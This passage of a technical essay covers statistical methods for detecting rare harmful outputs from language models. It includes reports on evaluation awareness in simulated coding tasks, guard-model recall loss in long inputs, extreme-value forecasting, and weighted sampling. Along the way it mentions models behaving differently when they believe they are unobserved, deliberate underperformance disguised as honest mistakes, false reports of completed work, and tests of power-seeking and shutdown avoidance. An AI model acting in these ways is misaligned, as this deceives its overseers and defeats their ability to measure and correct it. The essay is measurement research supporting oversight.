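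The results for coding agents are less reassuring. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Another language model simulated the tool responses. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real run from a pair. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

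Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in this simulation, 53% fewer than the 73 that GPT-5.6 Sol received. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed awareness of a test, so awareness that the models expressed probably doesn't explain Astra's lower count. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags is below about 5.5 in 100,000 simulated tasks. The rate could be higher in real use if a model carried out such plans only when it believed nobody was testing it.

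### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They sampled about 100,000 conversations and had newer models regenerate the final response in each.

The results were worse than with private data but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report average errors of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also correct about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

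The errors were largest where people now use the models differently. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. For a sample of this size, the rule of three gives a limit of 3 in 100,000. That is almost the same as OpenAI's limit for new behaviours in production, but it applies to the rate on WildChat prompts, which can be very different from the rate in ChatGPT for agent-like tasks.

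## Detecting a harmful share without identifying the outputs

The detection limits so far come from counting flags, which reduce each output to harmful or benign. Many judges also give each output a score. A large set of scores can show that some outputs are harmful even if no single score is high enough to show which. Detecting that a set contains harmful outputs can therefore be easier than identifying them.

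Suppose a judge's scores on benign outputs follow a normal distribution, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores on harmful outputs have the same spread but a higher mean, μ, called the shift. An evaluator has N scores, and a small unknown share θ of them belongs to harmful outputs. Statisticians call this a sparse mixture. If the shift is 2, a typical harmful output scores higher than about 98% of benign ones. But among a million benign outputs, about 23,000 also score above 2, so an evaluator can tell very little about any one output from a score of 2.

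### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a test for this problem from an idea of John Tukey's. In a story Tukey told his students, a young psychologist runs 250 hypothesis tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations (−0.43 for the psychologist), and called this measure the higher criticism.

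Tukey looked only at the 5% level. Donoho and Jin calculate the excess at every level and take the largest. For a set of scores, the steps are:

1. Convert each score to a p-value, the probability that a benign output would score at least that high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest.
3. For each i up to about N/2, calculate HCᵢ = √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
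4. Take the largest HCᵢ and declare harm if it is above a threshold.

Each HCᵢ compares the number of outputs scoring above a cut-off with the number expected if all were benign. This is the same calculation as counting excess flags, repeated at many cut-offs because the evaluator doesn't know which is best.

Trying many cut-offs makes a large excess more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. For one cut-off chosen in advance, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations at a 5% false-alarm risk. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, put it at about 3.3 for 125,000 scores, using a version that ignores p-values below 1/N, where N is the number of scores. Without this restriction, a single unusually high benign score can dominate the result, and the threshold rises to about 4.75.

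Their review includes a simulation of a million scores, with one in 1,000 shifted by 2. Over 100 repetitions, the test's values for these sets were well separated from its values for sets with no shifted scores.

| Cut-off | Scores above it if all are benign | Extra scores from 1,000 harmful outputs | Excess in standard deviations | Harmful share above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,655 | 683 | 1.9 | 0.5% |
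| 2 | 22,750 | 477 | 3.2 | 2% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 157 | 4.3 | 11% |
| 3.5 | 233 | 67 | 4.4 | 22% |
| 4 | 32 | 23 | 4.0 | 42% |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 65% |

The evidence for harm is strongest at a cut-off of about 3.5, well above the typical harmful score of 2, even though more than three-quarters of the outputs scoring above that cut-off are benign. Most outputs scoring above 4.5 are harmful, but they include only about six of the 1,000 harmful outputs. Averaging all the scores would give an excess of only 2 standard deviations.

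### The detection boundary

How large must the shift be for detection to be possible? The theory ties both the share and the shift to N:

θ = N^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln N)

A larger β means rarer harm, and a larger r means a larger shift. This β is unrelated to the miss risk from earlier sections. At r = 1, a typical harmful output scores about as high as the highest of N benign ones.

For β between 1/2 and 1, the mathematician Yuri Ingster proved that there is a sharp boundary. As N grows, the best possible test makes almost no errors if

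r > β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4

r > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4

If r is below the boundary, no test does meaningfully better than guessing. The best test compares the likelihood of the scores with and without harm, but the evaluator must know r and β to run it. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism reaches the same boundary without requiring either value. Picking out the individual harmful outputs is harder and requires r > β.

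With N = 1,000,000 and β = 0.75, θ is about 3.2 in 100,000, so the set contains about 32 harmful outputs. The detection boundary is r = 0.25, a shift of √(0.5 × 13.8), or about 2.6 standard deviations. Identifying individual outputs requires r = 0.75, a shift of about 4.6 standard deviations.

The next table gives the theoretical boundaries for a million outputs, in standard deviations.

| Harmful outputs | β | Higher criticism | Highest score alone | Identifying individual outputs |
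|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

With 32 or fewer harmful outputs, checking whether the highest score is surprisingly high works as well in theory as higher criticism, a more elaborate test. Higher criticism has an advantage only when harmful outputs are somewhat more common.

These boundaries apply in the limit as N grows, and a million outputs is too few to come close to that limit. With 32 harmful outputs and a shift of 2.6, the expected excess at the best cut-off is only about half a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes needed near the boundary can be enormous.

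We can instead use the earlier definition of a detection limit, with at most a 5% risk of each error. If the evaluator counts scores above 4.5, she expects 3.4 from benign outputs and needs at least eight in total to declare harm. The total reaches eight 95% of the time if the 32 harmful outputs have a shift of about 4. So at this sample size, the practical gap runs from roughly 4 to 4.6, much narrower than the theoretical gap from 2.6 to 4.6.

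An evaluator who can recognise harm by reading closely also has less need for this test. In the simulation with 1,000 harmful outputs, she could read the roughly 300 outputs that score above 3.5 and expect about 67 of them to be harmful. The test is probably most useful when reading an output can't show whether it is harmful, for example if a model sometimes does deliberately poor work that looks like an honest mistake, or when privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the outputs.

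### Why the benign scores have to be known

The p-values are correct only if the evaluator knows how benign outputs score, especially in the upper tail. Suppose the standard deviation of benign scores is 1.02 instead of the assumed 1. Then about 300 of a million benign outputs score above 3.5, compared with the expected 233. The 1,000 harmful outputs in the simulation also added about 67 scores above 3.5, so a set with no harmful outputs would look as if it contained some. An evaluator who estimates the standard deviation from 1,000 benign outputs will typically be wrong by about 2%.

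Errors can be much larger than this. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) shows gene-expression scores whose background should in theory have a standard deviation of 1, but the fitted value was 1.33. With that spread, more than 4,000 of a million background scores would exceed 3.5. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the estimated background can greatly change later results.

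An evaluator can avoid assuming a normal distribution by comparing each new score directly with the scores of a reference set of benign outputs. The p-value is then roughly the share of reference outputs that score at least as high. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies p-values of this kind. When harm is rare, this method needs a very large reference set. Of 100,000 benign outputs, only about 23 score above 3.5, give or take five. Scaled up to a million outputs, that uncertainty is about 48, or about 70% of the excess of 67 that the evaluator wants to detect. The calibration floor therefore applies to the tail of a score distribution as well as to a false positive rate.

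Using one reference set for every output also makes the p-values dependent, because an unrepresentative reference set distorts them all in the same direction. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) therefore rejects bounds based on higher criticism, which assume independence, and develops other lower bounds on the number of outliers in a set. In a harm evaluation, such a bound could support a claim like "at least 20 of these outputs are unusual" without identifying which ones, although unusual outputs need not be harmful.

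### Tests on language-model text

Researchers have applied higher criticism to text from language models, but mostly to find out who wrote it. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) look for a few human-edited sentences in an article that a model wrote. They score each sentence by how improbable its words are under a language model, since human sentences tend to be less predictable. They then use sentences known to come from the model to convert the scores to p-values, and combine the p-values with higher criticism.

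Much of their work is on estimating the background accurately. They adjust for sentence length and leave out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, because the scores depend on both subject and length. They also recommend setting the threshold from complete, unedited documents where possible, because neighbouring sentences are related. Harm scores would probably need similar adjustments, since long answers or answers on sensitive subjects may score higher even when benign.

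Related work concerns watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) uses higher criticism to detect them and finds that the method's theoretical advantage may appear only slowly as texts get longer. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) applies sparse-mixture theory to the harder task of locating the watermarked tokens. No published work appears to use higher criticism to detect harmful outputs.

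The closest experiment, in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses a different statistic. The researchers replaced between 1% and 50% of the responses in sets of 1,000 safe responses with unsafe ones. They then measured how far each set was from a reference set of safe responses, using the internal activations of a language model that had read both sets. As a control, they made the same replacements with safe answers to the same prompts.

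The test reliably distinguished the unsafe replacements from the control when they made up 5% of the outputs, but not 1% or 2%. Averaging the scores of Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, did so only at 10% or more. By comparison, the hypothetical judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate had a detection limit of 0.75% for 1,000 outputs. Liu and colleagues did not try a test that concentrates on the highest classifier scores. Such a test might have done better, because averages and whole-set distances give little weight to a few extreme outputs.

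### Judges that read many texts at once

All these tests score each output separately. To save time, an evaluator could instead give a language model a long list of texts and ask which are harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested this with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three small open models from 2024. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and asked each model to list the harmful ones by number. In the main experiment, inputs ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each. They repeated every setting 128 times.

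When the models judged one sentence at a time, they missed few harmful sentences but flagged far too many harmless ones. In a collection where 38% of the sentences were hateful, Llama-3 caught 89% of the hate speech but flagged 71% of all the sentences. With long lists, it flagged a share much closer to the true one, but its recall was lower. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed reduced both recall and precision. The other two models showed the same patterns.

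Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones. This resembles detecting a harmful share without identifying the outputs. As with any judge, however, the estimated share may be accurate only because missed harmful sentences and false flags cancel out.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rare harm, because every list contained at least 5% harmful sentences. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about 98% of 200-sentence lists would contain no harmful sentences. An evaluator would then need to know how often the model flags something in such a list, which the experiment did not measure.

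Newer models have the same problem with a single harmful passage in a long text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guard models, which are trained to detect unsafe text, in 15 configurations. They surrounded harmful passages with neutral Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average recall fell from 76% to 25%. The decline varied widely between models, with recall falling from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and from 56% to 7% for Llama Guard 4.

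Another test filled the long inputs with copies of the harmful passage to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original decline came from the surrounding harmless text. Harmless text from real conversations had a similar effect. Neither study tested the largest current models, which may do better.

This dilution differs from the one in the sparse-mixture theorem. In the theorem, the judge scores every output separately, so adding benign outputs doesn't change the scores of the harmful ones. It only adds more high benign scores, whose random variation hides the excess from the harmful outputs. In a long input, the harmless text changes how the model processes the harmful passage. Chen, Wu and Hu found that in six of the guard models, the attention on that passage (the weight it receives in the model's calculation) fell by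 a factor of 3 to 5. An evaluator therefore can't use the detection boundary to predict how much recall a judge will lose in long inputs. She has to measure the loss by inserting known harmful passages into inputs of the lengths she uses.

Splitting the input can recover much of this loss. Chen, Wu and Hu divided long texts into chunks of 64 to 512 words, depending on the model and input, and flagged a text if any of its chunks was flagged. At 32,000 words, this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 40% to 79% on their benchmark. Splitting would not help with the theorem's problem, because the judge there already reads each output alone.

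However, harmful texts are common in that benchmark, and chunking gives the judge more chances to wrongly flag a benign text. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 chunks of 256 words. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of benign chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 12% of completely benign texts of that length.

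## Rates that differ from prompt to prompt

Two models with the same prevalence θ can pose very different risks. Suppose the first gives a harmful response to every prompt once in 10,000 tries, while the second always gives a harmful response to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the others.

Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of responding harmfully to any prompt, while another always responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest. An evaluator who collects one response to each of 10,000 distinct prompts can't tell the models apart, because each has a 37% chance (0.9999 to the power of 10,000) of producing no harmful responses. If she instead samples 100 prompts 100 times each, that chance is still 37% for the first model but rises to 99% for the second, because 100 prompts will rarely include one on which it fails. In the other 1% of cases, she will usually see 100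 harmful responses and estimate the second model's rate at 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

The two models also differ for a user who keeps retrying. If he sends any one request 10,000 times, the first model has a 63% chance of complying at least once. The second complies on the first try with one request in 10,000 and never complies with the rest. A developer could perhaps repair the second model by finding the prompts on which it fails, but this wouldn't work for the first model, which fails at the same rate on every prompt.

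### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

Suppose the evaluator can afford N responses in total and takes m from each prompt. Let V_between be the variance of the elicitation probability p(x) across prompts, and V_within the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which measures the randomness of responses to a single prompt. The variance of the estimated rate is then

(m × V_between + V_within) / N

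Only the first term depends on m, and it is smallest at m = 1. So the best way to estimate an average rate is to sample one response from each of as many independent prompts as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a measurement unrelated to harm.

The two variances add up to θ(1 − θ). With one response per prompt, the uncertainty is therefore the same however unevenly harm is spread across prompts, and the ordinary bounds hold for both models above. With 100 responses per prompt, the standard deviation still equals the rate for the first model, but it is ten times the rate for the second.

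The rule assumes that new prompts cost nothing. If writing a prompt costs as much as sampling and judging K responses, the variance for a fixed total cost is lowest at

m = √(K × V_within / V_between)

For example, if K is 100 and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.1, then V_within is nine times V_between and the best m is 30. If the correlation is 0.5, the best m is 10.

Repeats become more useful when the evaluator wants to know what happens if users retry. The quantity to estimate is then the share of prompts that yield harm at least once in k attempts, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k across prompts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict this share for large k from small samples. They fit a beta distribution to the elicitation probabilities and give more of the sampling budget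 to prompts that have rarely or never yielded harm. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the ideal number of samples for a prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For a prediction of 1,000 attempts, this allocation gives the most samples to prompts that yield harm about once in 2,000 tries.

This allocation clearly helped on simulated data with a few very hard prompts among many easy ones. On their real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues found its separate benefit hard to isolate.

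The prompts least likely to yield harmful output matter most here because they are the last to do so. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that if the probability of harm follows a beta distribution across prompts, the share of prompts that have yielded no harm after k attempts falls as k^(−α), where a smaller α means more prompts with probabilities near zero. At α = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

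### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Elicitation probabilities can also be informative when an evaluation produces no harmful output. If the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting a harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance, the riskiest of 100,000 may well have a higher chance still. Jones and colleagues developed a forecasting method from this idea.

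They measured elicitation probabilities in three ways. First, they wrote one specific harmful answer and calculated the probability that the model gives exactly that answer. This method takes the least compute, a single pass through the model. Second, they calculated the probability of one informative keyword in that answer, given the prompt and the words before it. Third, they sampled many responses and counted how many contained the keyword. The first method misses every other wording of the same instructions, and Angell and colleagues later replaced this proxy with direct estimates of the probability of harm.

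The next step is to convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three types of distribution. They assume the type called Gumbel, partly by analogy with the smooth way in which models improve with more training. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, this suggests a straight line for the highest scores:

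log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues' printed formula has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.) Converting back to a probability gives p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

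Suppose an evaluator has scored 1,000 prompts and the highest scores lie exactly on a line. One prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁶. In natural logarithms, the line has a = −5.68 and b = −21.82. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51, so Q is −1.81 and p is about 0.2%. With the misprinted sign, p would be 99.7%.

A shortcut is to multiply the exponent by the same factor, here 6/9, for each tenfold increase in n along this line. The exponents are therefore −9, −6, −4 and −2.67, and 10^(−2.67) is about 0.2%.

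The line also implies an average harm rate of about 1 in 7.5 million. Over 99% of that average comes from prompts above the one-in-1,000 level, and the evaluation set would contain about one such prompt.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous substances, 10 chemical and 9 biological. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts about each, then removed prompts that already contained the keyword. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

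The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

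They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 330 for the simpler method. These forecasts went up to 500,000 prompts, although the researchers reached that number by reusing the 100,000 they had.

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecast of the highest probability was off by a factor of about 1.5, while reusing the highest probability from the evaluation set was off by a factor of about 3. This test is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but the problem was easier because the smallest nonzero estimate from 100 responses is 1%, and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts.

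Another experiment tested misaligned choices in ordinary use. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average forecast error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28 respectively when no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

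None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to one day of ChatGPT messages would span more than six. Small errors in the shape of the tail grow quickly over that range, although Jones and colleagues write that reaching billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot.

### If the tail bends

The forecast assumes that the straight line continues past the highest observed score. A Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee this, because the maximum of normally distributed scores also approaches a Gumbel distribution, yet log S for a normal distribution curves downwards. A straight line therefore eventually predicts scores that are too high.

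Statisticians describe the shape of a tail with the tail index, ξ. It is zero for a tail that forms a straight line on this plot, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. The next table continues the worked example with three values of ξ. All three curves pass through the same two points at the top.

| Prompts with at least this risk | ξ = −0.3 | ξ = 0 (straight line) | ξ = 0.3 |
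|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 1.7% | 95% |

Ten scores are too few to tell which column is right. The standard error of an estimated ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores used, so with ten scores and ξ near zero it is about 0.32. That formula is for large samples, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

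Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined how many scores a claim about ξ requires. The question was whether two models with about the same average toxicity, and about the same average in their worst tenth of responses, can still differ in ξ. To detect a difference of Δ with 80% probability at a 5% false-alarm risk, when ξ is near zero, an evaluator needs at least

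15.7/Δ² scores above the threshold, for each model

For Δ = 0.1, that is 1,570 scores. If the threshold picks out the top 5%, she needs about 31,400 prompts per model. This is a lower bound because Zhou also required non-overlapping confidence intervals and an estimated difference above 0.1. In simulations with a true difference of 0.1, this stricter test succeeded at most about 46% of the time.

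Estimates of ξ can be misleading when they are based on too few prompts. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

In the larger runs, Zhou scored responses with Detoxify, a classifier that gives a toxicity probability between 0 and 1. At the top 5% of scores, four open models appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. These values had to be artefacts, because a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a heavy tail in this sense. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the estimates at the top 1% fell to between −0.18 and 0.

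None of the six pairs of models passed all of Zhou's checks. One pair passed at a single threshold, but its estimates changed too much at neighbouring thresholds. This negative result is fairly weak, because only one pair had averages similar enough to test the question. That pair's difference in ξ was 0.095, just under the required 0.1, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Zhou measured the toxicity of single responses, not elicitation probabilities, so the study doesn't test Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Jones and colleagues assume ξ = 0 instead of estimating it, which avoids estimation noise but leaves the assumption unchecked. Checking it would take far more scores than the ten used in the forecast.

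### If the riskiest prompts are missing

The forecast also assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small evaluation set can miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 in the worked example uses a trick that works half the time. A set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the forecast for 100,000 prompts will still be 0.2%. But those 100,000 prompts will contain about ten with the trick, so the true highest probability will almost certainly be at least 50%. The average harm rate will be about 1 in 20,000, hundreds of times higher than the line implies. The second model at the start of this section is the extreme case, because nobody could predict which prompts it fails on from its scores on ordinary prompts.

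Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, using eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They scored each prompt by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. Forecasts made from 44 prompts were too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

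This is a harsh test, because Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 prompts, and an offensive first word is a poor measure of harm. The direction of the error may also depend on the size of the evaluation set. In a related experiment with one small model, tenfold extrapolations of a similar score were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts, but too high when made from 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error by source. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, and a curved tail can push it either way. A kind of prompt missing from the sample makes it too low, and no forecasting formula can correct for that if scores on common prompts are little help in predicting scores on rare ones. They therefore suggest fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of this fine-tuning that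 barely changed the model cut the squared error to about a third. The training requires scores on prompt sets as large as the deployment being simulated, so it makes most sense for a developer who will later need many forecasts from small sets.

A real change in the prompts is harder still. Jones and colleagues did not test one, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different tails, so checking that two sets of prompts look similar overall is not enough. In their construction, only 2 prompts in every N differ, where N is the number of deployment prompts, which is 0.002% for a deployment of 100,000 prompts.

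Angell and colleagues' forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but they split rewordings of the same 309 requests at random between the seen and unseen sets, so nearly every request appeared in both.

### Forecasts below the detection limit

A forecast can describe rates far below what an evaluation can detect. At the worked example's average rate of 1 in 7.5 million, an evaluator with a perfect judge would need about 22 million random responses to be 95% sure of seeing at least one harmful output. She has scored only 1,000 prompts and may not have seen any harmful output. She can report that a straight-line tail predicts that 100,000 prompts would include one with a 0.2% risk of a harmful output, but she has not detected harm.

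A low forecast is not an upper bound either. Unlike the rule of three, the forecast depends on the shape of the tail and has no guaranteed error rate. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

The probabilities used in a forecast also depend on how tokens are sampled. When a model samples from all possible tokens, almost any sentence, including a harmful one, has some tiny probability. If a product samples only from the more likely tokens, the true probability of that harmful sentence may be exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probabilities of individual rare events directly, and describes such estimates as complementary to forecasting because they could serve as its inputs.

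The evaluator can use the forecast to decide where to look. If she scores 100,000 new prompts and finds one with a risk near 0.2%, about 1,400 responses to that prompt give her a 95% chance of seeing the harmful output. If she sees one and confirms it by reading, she has a detection that, unlike the forecast, doesn't depend on the shape of the tail.

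## Filtering and weighted sampling before judging

A forecast can help an evaluator choose which prompts to test, and a classifier that takes little compute can help her choose which of the model's existing outputs to read. She scores every output with the classifier, then reads mostly the suspicious ones. This raises the share of harmful outputs in what she reads, an effect known as enrichment, without changing the model or the prevalence of harm.

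If 100 of 1,000,000 outputs are harmful and a reviewer can read 10,000, a random sample of that size contains one harmful output on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If a filter passes 1% of all outputs, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones, a reviewer who reads the 10,000 that pass and makes no mistakes finds 80. The filter raises the harmful share of the outputs she reads from 0.01% to 0.8%, an 80-fold enrichment.

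The detection limit falls by the same factor. By the rule of three, the limit is 30 in 100,000 for a random sample of 10,000 outputs. With the filter, an average of three harmful outputs must pass, which requires a prevalence of 3/(0.8 × 1,000,000), or about 0.4 in 100,000. Reading all million outputs would lower the limit only to 0.3 in 100,000.

### What a hard filter leaves out

The other 20 harmful outputs are among the 990,000 that nobody reads. The combined recall of a filter and a judge is the filter's recall multiplied by the judge's recall on the outputs that pass, so it can't exceed 80% here even with a perfect judge.

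The evaluator doesn't know that the filter caught 80% of the harmful outputs, because she sees only the ones that passed it. Suppose she reads 1,000 random outputs from the rest and finds no harm, as she would about 98% of the time. The upper bound on the harmful rate in the rest is then 0.3%, so it could contain up to 2,970 harmful outputs. As far as she can tell, the filter may have caught only 80 out of 3,050. To show that it caught at least half, she would need to read about 37,000 outputs from the rest without finding harm, nearly four times her original budget.

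A fixed filter can also mislead her when she compares models. Suppose an updated model still produces 100 harmful outputs per million, but 80 of them are now of a kind the filter misses. The number she finds falls from 80 to 20, which looks like a 75% improvement.

The outputs a filter misses depend partly on its input. Anthropic has trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to detect harmful requests. They need little extra computation because they reuse calculations the model makes anyway. However, these probes are applied only to the prompt. A filter of this kind would probably miss a false report of completed work, since the request that led to it may be ordinary.

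The user's reaction is another possible signal. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how reasoning models can find previously unknown misbehaviour in real conversations from the way users respond. But a filter based on users' reactions could miss dangerous instructions that a user asked for, because that user may be satisfied with them.

### Giving every output a chance

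The evaluator can correct for uneven selection if every output has a known, nonzero chance of being in the sample. She then weights each harmful output she finds by one divided by its selection probability.

In the simplest version, called stratified sampling, she draws at random from each of two groups. Suppose she reads 5,000 of the 10,000 filtered outputs and 5,000 of the other 990,000. A harmful output from the filtered group counts as 2, and one from the rest counts as 198. On average she finds 40 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so the average estimate is

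40 × 2 + 0.101 × 198 = 100 harmful outputs per million

The estimate is unbiased (right on average), but any single estimate can be far off. About nine times in ten, she finds no harmful outputs in the rest and estimates roughly 80. In most of the other cases, she finds one there and estimates about 278.

The table compares several ways to divide 10,000 reads, assuming that she makes no mistakes.

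| Reads from the filtered group | Reads from the rest | Harmful outputs found on average | Average estimate per million | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (random sample) | About 9,900 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 72 | 100 | 141 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 100 | 63 |
| 1,700 | 8,300 | 14 | 100 | 52 |

With only 1,000 reads in the rest, the estimate is less precise than one from a random sample, even though she finds 72 times as many harmful outputs. The last row is close to the best split for estimating the rate, which divides the reads in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels (1 for harmful, 0 for benign). Here that puts five-sixths of the reads in the rest, where she will probably find nothing. If she wants examples to study, she should read the filtered group first.

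None of this works if the selection probabilities are unknown or zero. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are conversations on which earlier models failed, so their selection probabilities are unknown. Williams and colleagues therefore had to forecast production rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, between earlier models' scores on the set and their production rates. This works only if the relationship stays the same for the new model.

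*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines errors that arise when researchers use language models to label text, describes two ways to select texts. In the first, people check the texts about which the model reports the lowest confidence. The remaining texts have no chance of selection, so reweighting can't recover what they contain. The second samples texts in proportion to a predicted chance of error and mixes in 10% uniform sampling for stability. This uniform share ensures that no text counts for more than ten times what it would in a uniform random sample.

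### Pinterest's sampling design

Pinterest's daily measurement replaces the two groups with a weight that varies from post to post. Dobi and colleagues give each post the weight

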